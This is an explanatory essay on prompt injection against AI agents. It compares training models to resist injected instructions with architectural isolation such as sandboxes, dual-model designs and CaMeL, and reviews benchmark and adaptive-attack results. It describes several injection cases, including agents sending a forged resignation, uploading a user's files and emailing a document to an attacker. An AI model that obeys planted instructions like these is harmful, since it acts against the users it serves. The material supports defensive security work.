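# Does training AI models to resist prompt injection discourage the isolation of AI agents?

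## Prompt injection, the two kinds of defence, and the claim in dispute

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, an AI system that predicts how text continues. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, to make the model act against its user or operator. The term dates from 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, puts the attack first on its list for language model applications. It matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out a task, for example by sending email, running commands or browsing the web. An agent that follows a planted instruction may move money or give away files, whereas a chatbot that follows one produces bad text.

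Developers can defend against prompt injection by training the model to ignore planted instructions, or by building the surrounding system so that a fooled model can do little harm. Training has improved considerably as of 2026, and this progress has raised the worry that people who deploy agents will trust the model and neglect the surrounding system. Others argue that any layered defence needs a robust model as one of its layers.

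### How an email takes over an assistant

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's testing of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. An attacker sends the user an email instructing the agent to write to the chief executive and resign on the user's behalf. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While going through the inbox, the agent finds the attacker's email, treats it as authoritative and sends the resignation instead of writing the reply. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a password or a flaw in the mail server.

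A human assistant would be unlikely to mistake a stranger's letter for an employer's request, but a language model receives both in one stream of text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe how an agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' output into a single context, with markers between the parts. The model still processes everything as one sequence, and an attacker's text can imitate the trusted parts.

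Programmers have solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers now send the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets a name as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may have no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and does not distinguish instructions from data. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority tricked it.

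*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when a model holds instructions and data in one shared internal representation and nothing enforces a separation. The proof does not establish how rare failures can become. The security writer Bruce Schneier holds both that prevention is impossible in general and that developers are getting much better at it in specific cases (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026).

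### Training the model, and limiting what it can do

Training-based resistance is a model's learned tendency to ignore injected instructions. For Atlas, OpenAI used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to train a second model to write injections. This attacker tries each injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. Because the resistance is part of the model, it is present wherever the model is used and requires nothing from the user. It can also be strong. On one benchmark that Schneier reports, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But no mechanism outside the model enforces the resistance. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal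 for a new agent design, argues that training improves the model's judgements but does not constrain its actions.

Architectural isolation means placing limits in the system around the model, so that they hold even when an attacker has fooled the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that a carefully designed agent system might stay secure even though the model inside it is vulnerable. An Atlas agent that couldn't send email could still have drafted a resignation letter, but the letter would have remained an unsent draft for the user to find.

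Four measures are at issue. Capability restriction denies the agent tools, data or network access, for example by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own files and few connections. In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison proposed, one model plans and uses the tools while a second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted email. Control- and data-flow separation, of which CaMeL is the best-known example, fixes the agent's steps from the user's request alone, so the hostile message cannot add a step when the agent opens it. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. Human confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Unlike the others, this measure holds against a fooled model only if the person is paying attention.

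### The worry

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that nearly everything companies do to secure their agents aims to stop the model from being fooled, and that an architecture which depends on this is unsound. It also describes how companies gain false confidence when they connect an insecure agent to real systems and nothing bad happens. Each quiet day makes the next risky connection feel safer. In the article's account, these quiet days are mostly luck, but a model that resists nearly every attack would produce many more of them.

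The worry as a whole runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. More robust models raise deployers' confidence in their agents.
2. That confidence makes deployers drop isolation, or never build it.
3. The result is more harm than if the models had been weaker.

Signs of confidence are easy to find, at least among vendors and the press. The Decoder published an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team said the company should have called its latest security post "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. These examples don't measure what deployers believe, and some of the confidence may be deserved.

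Confidence also need not lead anyone to give up isolation. Willison (2026) read the same Anthropic post, said he would love to believe it, and resolved to work harder on keeping his agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* is a less clear case. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. It credits safeguards and training with steadily reducing the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage grows with capability and access. Confidence seems to have led Anthropic to grant more access, yet the same document reports that most of the company's engineering effort goes into containment. Anthropic seems to have loosened limits on what the agent may reach while strengthening others.

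The claim about net harm is the hardest to establish. Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage when one does. At the benchmark rates above, 20.0% and 2.0%, a deployer who switched from the weaker model to the stronger one and removed the sandbox would face more expected harm only if removing it made successful attacks more than ten times as damaging, or attracted enough extra attacks to make up the difference. This could happen, since a whole company's email is worth far more than ten times what one folder is. The factor of ten is only an illustration, because benchmark rates are not rates in the field. But someone can accept that deployers trade isolation for robustness and still think that the trade leaves them safer. The comparison with weaker models is also complicated because many deployers would not have given a weaker agent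 the job at all, and so would have avoided the harm but gone without the benefit.

### The case for a robust model as one layer

Isolation protects an agent by keeping untrusted content from affecting its actions, but many useful tasks require the agent to act on that content. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command to detect, so the right response depends on whether the approval is real. A system that lets nothing in the email affect its actions will ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones. If the email can affect its actions, the system needs some way to judge whether the approval is genuine. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies the same limitation in designs such as CaMeL, which cannot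 express tasks whose steps must depend on untrusted data. If deployers want such tasks done, the model therefore still has to make some of these judgements.

Isolation can also fail. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that allowed traffic only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could instruct Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. The sandbox, working as designed, allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model could not have helped because nothing looked anomalous, but this seems too quick. Claude was obeying instructions hidden in a file, which injection training is supposed to prevent, and if it had ignored them, the files would not have been uploaded.

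OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the layers work together in ChatGPT. Most attacks the company sees try to make the assistant pass a secret from the conversation to a third party, and most of those fail because the trained model refuses. When the model follows the injected instruction, a separate mechanism looks for the outgoing information and blocks it or asks the user. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, provides some experimental support for training. Of the three further defences the researchers tested, only the one that retrained the model measurably reduced successful attacks. A CaMeL-style design and a system of tool permissions made no detectable difference. The researchers limit that finding to their own adaptations of the two designs, and a poor adaptation of a good design would give the same result.

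The argument has a weak point, though, because injection training may not cover a gap that only the model can cover. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email agent whose user wanted a summary and had not authorised any replies. The emails falsely claimed that the agent had permission to respond. An ordinary Llama model replied 54.0% of the time, while a version trained against injection replied 88.2% of the time. This is only one model and one training method, but it is evidence against treating robustness to injection and good judgement about untrusted content as the same property.

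The two camps are closer on the engineering than they sound. Despite its impatient tone about attempts to make models impossible to fool, the O'Reilly article says that companies should abandon none of them. The disagreement is about whether adding one protection leads deployers to leave out another. Those who favour training can answer that such substitution is rare, that the benefits of training outweigh the harm, or that the remedy is to insist on isolation rather than leave models easy to fool.

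### Dropping or never adopting, training or classifiers

Evidence about deployers' behaviour tends to blur the distinction between dropping a safeguard and never adopting it. When a deployer drops a safeguard, an observer can find a record of the change, such as a release note or a new default, but must still establish the motive. Anthropic moved part of Cowork out of its virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one) because the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It did not cite greater trust in Claude as a reason. There is no such record when a company launches its first agent without a sandbox. The company may trust the model, lack the engineers, or not understand the attack, which David C reports that many security professionals with web experience misunderstand. Attributing the omission to robust models would require comparing that company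 with similar ones that used weaker models. Since so many deployers are new to agents, omission could easily be the larger effect as well as the harder one to observe.

The other distinction is between a model's trained resistance and the classifiers that developers place around it. These classifiers are separate models that inspect incoming content or proposed actions and flag or block the suspicious ones. Anthropic groups classifiers and training together as defences of "the model", and published results often combine them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, and which Willison discusses, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Because the test measured the models and classifier together, the result alone does not show how much the training contributed. A classifier sits outside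 the main model, but that does not make it a form of isolation, because an attacker may be able to fool it too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that new sessions on several plans will start in that mode, which is evidence of trust in a classifier and a model together, but weaker evidence of trust in training alone.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, and they differ in what they can show about cause. Attack tests show how much confidence a model deserves, and tests of isolated agents show what a deployer loses by going without isolation, but neither kind of test shows how deployers choose. Economic theory can identify when a sensible deployer would swap one protection for the other, but not whether real deployers do. Experiments on human approval can isolate causes, but only for how people respond to an agent's requests. Product records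 establish the order of events and usually not the motive. Incidents and expert advice sometimes reveal the motive in individual cases, but they don't include a count of the deployments where nothing went wrong.

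## Attack tests: how far training has made models resist injection

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In several of the company's tests, planted instructions succeeded about a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Less than six weeks after the release, Anthropic published a test in which a stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in nine out of ten attempts. Most of the difference between these results comes from the attacker, so how far a trained model can be trusted depends heavily on who is likely to attack it and how hard they will try.

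### How developers train resistance

A language model learns to follow instructions by training on examples in which following them is the right answer. Unless other examples teach it otherwise, it will probably treat an instruction in a web page the same way as one its user typed. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) by ranking instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and any in text from tools or websites last.

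They then built training examples in which the sources agree or conflict. If a developer sets up a travel assistant and the user asks for answers in Spanish, the instructions don't conflict, and the model learns to comply. If the user tells the assistant to forget the developer's rules, the model learns to answer as though that request were missing. The researchers used a blunter rule for websites and tool outputs, training the model to ignore every instruction in them. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since superseded, and found that it became more resistant even to kinds of attack they had left out of the training. OpenAI still uses the ranking. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and an indirect one as malicious instructions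 in material that reaches the model through a tool.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. They started from ordinary exercises, such as an instruction to summarise a review followed by the review itself. Into the review they pasted an instruction from some other exercise, say a request to list three capital cities. The better answer summarises the review and the worse one lists the capitals. Because the researchers had planted the instruction themselves, they knew which answer was which and needed nobody to judge them. Training then minimises this loss:

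L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt with the planted instruction, y_w is the answer that ignores the instruction, and y_l is the answer that obeys it. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. At the start of training the two models agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y_w and cuts that of y_l to a tenth of its starting value, the loss falls to about 0.55 when β is 0.1.

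Training on good answers alone would raise the probability of y_w without directly lowering that of y_l. Chen and colleagues reported that their method brought attack success below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training set. But the loss acts directly only on the prompts in that set, so the developer has to test whether the resistance carries over to very different prompts.

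A fixed training set also becomes outdated once attackers find a new trick, so developers now generate attacks during training, as OpenAI does with the attacking model it built for Atlas. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI trained another attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. Such training covers the attacks that the attacking model finds, but a person who searches in a different way may still get through.

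### Results on attacks prepared in advance

The most widely quoted figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes the benchmark's July version. Competitors attacked agents in 28 scenarios that involved writing code, using tools or operating a computer screen. They tried to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The organisers kept 1,130 distinct attacks that tended to work on more than one model, and these became the test for newer models.

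A single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Attacks on Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other company, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between Claude models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that make those models look more resistant than they are. On the other hand, a model that contestants attacked during the contest is at a disadvantage because it faces attacks tailored to it, so Anthropic treats the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable.

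Rankings also change from test to test. On Gray Swan's list, Sol resisted attacks better than the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra (30.4% attack success within 15 attempts) and Luna (43.9%). TechRepublic reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, where attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol.

Anthropic's browser test is closer to a real product. The company ran each model inside Claude Cowork in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each, using injections written by professional attackers. It arranged the pages so that the model always saw the attack. The attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, none succeeded against Opus 5. Besides its classifier, auto mode includes probes that look for injections in what the agent reads. The Decoder's "solved"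 headline is based on the result with auto mode, and the article notes that the result holds only with that mode on.

The browser results also suggest that more capable models aren't automatically more resistant. Attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, but in only 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5. Training aimed at injection is therefore a likely reason for the improvement in Opus 5. This is an inference, because Anthropic publishes the attack rates but little about the training that produced them.

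Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each on every model, without showing them to Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on Sol succeeded in 5.83% of runs with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, and in 19.03% with full access and no reviewer.

Anthropic also published results for its latest models with the permission checks off, which helps separate the effect of training from that of the classifier. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 runs if that average covers the same three models. The models stopped nearly every attack on their own, which left little room to measure what auto mode added. This is among the best evidence available that training deserves some trust.

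However, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model, and none of the models in the published comparison had faced an attacker who adapted to its responses. One might expect attacks tuned on a Claude model to work better on other Claude models than on Sol, so the gap between the companies is impressive. But Anthropic may also have trained its later models against the kinds of attacks that were beating Opus 4.7.

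Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results on a longer Gray Swan list, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers beat Opus 5 in 0.4% of single attempts and 4.8% of the time within 15 attempts, roughly double the July figures. The scenarios and attacks were different, and Anthropic had released no new version of Opus 5 in between. Some requests now went to an older model, but Anthropic found that this did not raise the rate on this benchmark. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 had in either month, at 0.1% and 1.0%. Attackers beat Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts.

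### Repeated attempts and weak spots

If attempts were independent and each had the same probability p of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Opus 5 in July, with p at 0.2% and n at 15, this gives 3.0%, while Gray Swan's benchmark recorded 2.0%. For Sol, with p at 3.1%, it gives about 38%, while the benchmark recorded 20.0%. Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%, but the gap for Sol is far too wide for rounding to explain.

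An older result shows the same thing more plainly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred.

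The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. A hypothetical model might never fail in four out of five scenarios and fail 15.5% of the time in the fifth. Its average failure rate would be 3.1%, the same as Sol's, but an attacker who made 15 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would succeed at least once only 18% of the time. Repeated attempts would almost always break the weak scenario but never the others. The example's results are close to what the benchmark recorded for Sol.

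Anthropic's July tests give direct evidence of this clustering. In one, an automated attacker made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 across 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. About 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. If each attempt had the same independent 3.70% chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about 40 environments.

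So, averaged over scenarios, repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if the attempts were independent. But a deployer runs one particular agent, and its job may resemble one of the scenarios where the model is weak. In the 11 browser environments where any attack succeeded, roughly four in ten attempts did, more than ten times the published average.

A model sometimes resists injection well in one kind of task and poorly in another. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Fable 5.1 is far more resistant, but screen tasks are still its weakest area. On the September list, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time for screen tasks, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.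 Someone who deploys an agent to click through websites should probably look at the figure for screen tasks rather than the overall one.

Failures can also cluster across victims. In its September card, Anthropic describes an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and so reaches every agent that summarises one. At a success rate of 0.2%, such an email would have two victims on average. But the agents may all run the same model on much the same task, so their failures would tend to coincide. Most such emails would then have no victims, and an occasional one would have a great many.

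### What zero successes can rule out

No attack succeeded in 720 runs, but the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Solving (1 − p)^720 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.4%. If the runs were independent, a deployer could be 95% confident that the true rate under these test conditions was no higher than about 0.4%.

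But the 720 runs are ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and the clustering in the other tests suggests that a repeat adds much less information than a new scenario. If only the scenarios count as independent, the equation becomes (1 − p)^72 = 0.05 and the limit rises to about 4%. Testing three models does little to lower this limit, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

The best estimate of the limit probably lies between the two. The 4% is a limit on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would succeed. If attacks in those scenarios worked about four times in ten, as in the browser test, the limit on the success rate per attempt would be a little under 2%. This is only a rough guide, because it relies on the clustering seen in a different test. For the browser test, where none of the 1,290 attempts across 129 environments succeeded, the same two calculations give limits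 of about 0.2% and 2.3%.

All of these limits account only for bad luck in the sample. They hold only if the attacks a deployer will meet resemble the ones in the test, and ten thousand more runs of the same 72 scenarios would not make that assumption any safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that in its tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

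Attacks have also succeeded with auto mode on. In July, one succeeded against Opus 4.8. In September, one of the browser attacks on Fable 5 succeeded after the session had switched to Opus 4.8.

### Attacks that adapt

A static test replays a list of attacks written beforehand. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the defended system responds and revises the attack. The two methods can produce very different results, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. The study used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

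In each automated method, a program proposes attacks, runs them against the defended model, scores how close each came to succeeding, uses the scores to propose better ones, and repeats. Depending on the defence, the researchers improved the attacks using gradients (calculations of which small changes to the text would help most), reinforcement learning or random search. They also ran a competition for human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The researchers also broke Meta SecAlign, a later version of the preference-optimisation method.

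The study does not settle how a model from 2026 would fare. The defences were mostly research prototypes and filters built around models that are now old, and few were trained on anything like the number of generated attacks that a large developer can now use. The tests also favoured the attackers, who knew how the defences worked and had a great many attempts.

The study's point about method is harder to dismiss. A defence's success against attacks that predate it is weak evidence that it will stop attacks designed to defeat it. Anthropic accepts this point. Both of its system cards cite the study when warning that fixed lists of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's lead authors, contributed to the Anthropic article that reports the Trajectory Labs results.

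Anthropic also runs a tougher test using Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then uses it on the new model in the same scenarios without further training, making 200 attempts at each. In July, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% and 23 scenarios.

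Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. According to Anthropic, this attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With probes switched on, its success rate fell to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The 2025 study had found the same pattern in the 12 defences it tested. Attacks almost never succeeded at first, but the defences failed almost completely once somebody built a better attacker.

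The September figures include responses from an older model, Opus 4.8, which may answer in place of the newer model when Anthropic's classifiers detect possible misuse, such as help with hacking. In a September rerun of the original Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 served 57% of the requests to Opus 5 that received a valid response, and the attack success rate was 2.68%, compared with 0.56% in July. Opus 4.8 must also account for some of the successful attacks behind the 90.93% figure, but it can hardly account for all of them. If it served the same share of requests in that harder test and every attack on it succeeded, nearly 80% of the attacks on Opus 5 would still have succeeded. Anthropic confirms that attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

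The results for Fable 5.1 are more encouraging for training. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, but every success came from an answer by Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Taken at face value, Fable 5.1 withstood an attacker that nearly always succeeded against Opus 5.

Two doubts remain about that result. The misuse classifiers decided which requests Fable 5.1 got to answer, and an injection that asks for a malicious command is likely to trigger them, so the 2,826 it answered may have been the milder attacks. Anthropic also doesn't report that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Fable 5.1, as a fully adaptive test would require. Under this attack, a deployer who chose Fable 5.1 for coding because of its robustness would have received Opus 4.8's answers about 64% of the time.

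Anthropic considers the stronger test useful as a stress test but unrealistic as a threat. It argues that real attackers don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. This is a fair point about an agent that a company built for its own use and keeps private, but it is much less persuasive for products like Claude Code and Cowork, which anyone can buy. An attacker can set up their own copy, test attacks on it without a victim noticing the failures, and send out only one that works. The copy doesn't even need to run the same model as the victim's. The September browser test used attacks first generated against Opus 4.7, and some still worked on every newer model when the safeguards were off.

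### What a deployer can conclude

Published attack success rates for Opus 5 alone range from 0.2% to over 90%. The table gives the rate per attempt, with the model reasoning before it acts. The September rows include some answers from Opus 4.8.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attacks | Without injection safeguards | With probes or auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan list, July | 1,130 from a public contest | 0.2% | not reported |
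| Gray Swan list, September | 1,804 from public contests | 0.4% | not reported |
| Shade, coding, July | Tuned on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Browser, July | Written by professional attackers for 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% |
| Stronger Shade, coding, September | Tuned for longer on the same 40 scenarios | 90.93% | 18.21% |

A deployer can be fairly sure that replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 makes a ready-made attack less likely to work. In every July test that compared the two without safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5, and most of the differences were large. Someone who copies a known injection from the internet and pastes it into a web page will usually fail against the best current models. These results support Schneier's view that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

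The percentages are all success rates for attacks that the agent has already encountered, not the chance that an agent will come to harm on a given day. The testers often made sure that the agent encountered the attack. Most emails and web pages contain no injection, so the risk per task is normally far below the risk per attack. The size of the gap depends on how many people are attacking the deployer's agents, which no benchmark measures.

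The low figures are little reassurance against a skilled attacker who has a reason to target this deployer and time to practise. It is sensible to assume that such a person will find an attack that works on Opus 5 when it does coding work. The evidence for Fable 5.1 is more encouraging but too indirect to reverse that assumption, and neither set of results shows that prompt injection has been solved.

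The figures also go out of date quickly. Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's list doubled between July and September without a new version of the model, and by 11 November *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was reviewing the system card for Fable 5.1's successor. A deployer who relies on a published rate needs to know which model is running, on what kind of task, and whether the attacks in the test were written before or after that model came out. It would be better to test the deployer's own agent, with its real tools and permissions, and let the tester keep adjusting the attack. That test should also record how often the agent still finishes its work, because an agent that ignored everything it read would have a perfect score against injection.

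## Tests of isolated agents: what isolation guarantees, what it costs and what it adds to a robust model

A model's resistance to prompt injection depends on how well the attacker writes, and isolation is meant to remove that dependence. Tests of isolated agents suggest that it largely does, but the strictest designs also fail many of the tasks that users set them. These designs add little protection to the best current models against ready-made attacks. They also leave some decisions to the model, and its training is often the only protection for those decisions.

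### Removing one of three abilities

Capability restriction is the simplest form of isolation, but it is hard to choose what to take away, since an agent with no access to anything is safe but useless. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that the danger of data theft comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Taking away any one of the three stops the theft, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

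A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector that let agents use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Through it, an agent could read bug reports that anyone can file, read the user's private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see. An agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because even loading an image can send data to an attacker inside the image's web address. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the published attacks of this kind, usually by blocking the agent's means of sending data out rather than waiting for a better model. People who connect tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them, and he advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

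Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers harmful actions as well as theft. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without real data, writing only to trusted recipients, or sending a message only after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three, Meta requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

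A list of trusted recipients would not have stopped the resignation email in OpenAI's test of Atlas, because the chief executive would surely have been on the list. But a user who read the draft would probably have noticed the problem.

Meta's rule also applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", so isolation is a stand-in for robustness that models do not yet have. A deployer who stopped following the rule because models had become reliable would be acting as Meta intended. But Meta does not say what failure rate would count as reliable. One deployer might judge Opus 5 reliable enough from its results on known attacks, while another might conclude the opposite from its results against a stronger attacker. Meta says the rule supplements ordinary security principles such as least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) rather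 than replacing them, and does not suggest that those principles expire.

### Two models instead of one

An email assistant that can't read strangers' emails is of little use. The dual-model pattern keeps all three abilities in the system but divides them between models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, calls the model with the tools "privileged" and the model that reads untrusted content "quarantined". Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

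Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and passes only that label back. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the output as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display $VAR2. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model cannot delete anything.

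Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may pass on a choice from a fixed set, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", if the controller confirms that the choice is one of the permitted options. An attacker might still make the model choose the wrong option, but couldn't use the answer to send a new instruction.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected such assistants to be complicated to build and worse to use, and he worried that a developer adding a feature could accidentally let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

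Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a different flaw. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes adds a new address for Bob, and the quarantined model returns it when it reads them. The privileged model, which can't see the address, then sends the document to the attacker, so the assistant has taken the steps the user wanted but with the wrong data.

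### How CaMeL handles the same request

CaMeL, which the DeepMind researchers designed to fix this flaw, checks the data as well as the steps. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

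```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model finishes this plan before any model reads the notes. If the notes also contain an instruction to forward the company's payroll, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program forwards the payroll and the quarantined model has no tools.

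CaMeL then runs the plan with an interpreter, software that carries out a program step by step. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. When it opens the notes, it labels them as coming from a source that others can edit. The quarantined model reads the planted line and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the notes because it came from them.

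Before it runs the last line, the interpreter checks a policy, which in this example allows an email to go out only if the recipient is trusted. The attacker's address came from an untrusted source and is not among the user's known addresses, so the interpreter stops and shows the user a confirmation box with the unfamiliar address in it. Although the attacker has fooled the quarantined model, the email won't be sent unless the user approves it.

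The outcome now depends on the user. The same box would have appeared if Bob really had changed his address, and a user who had seen many such boxes might approve this one without reading it. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users may tire of these requests and that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. He still considered CaMeL the first credible defence against injection that did not rely on adding more AI. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, also thought it an important advance.

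### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's firmest guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) defines as the condition that every action an agent takes belongs to a plan derived from the user's trusted request. A further condition, data-flow integrity, requires that untrusted data can't determine which approved branch of the plan runs or set details that matter for security, such as the recipient of an email.

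In Bob's case, the fixed program protects the control flow, but only the policy on recipients protects the data flow. Without that policy, the agent would have followed its plan exactly and still sent the document to the attacker.

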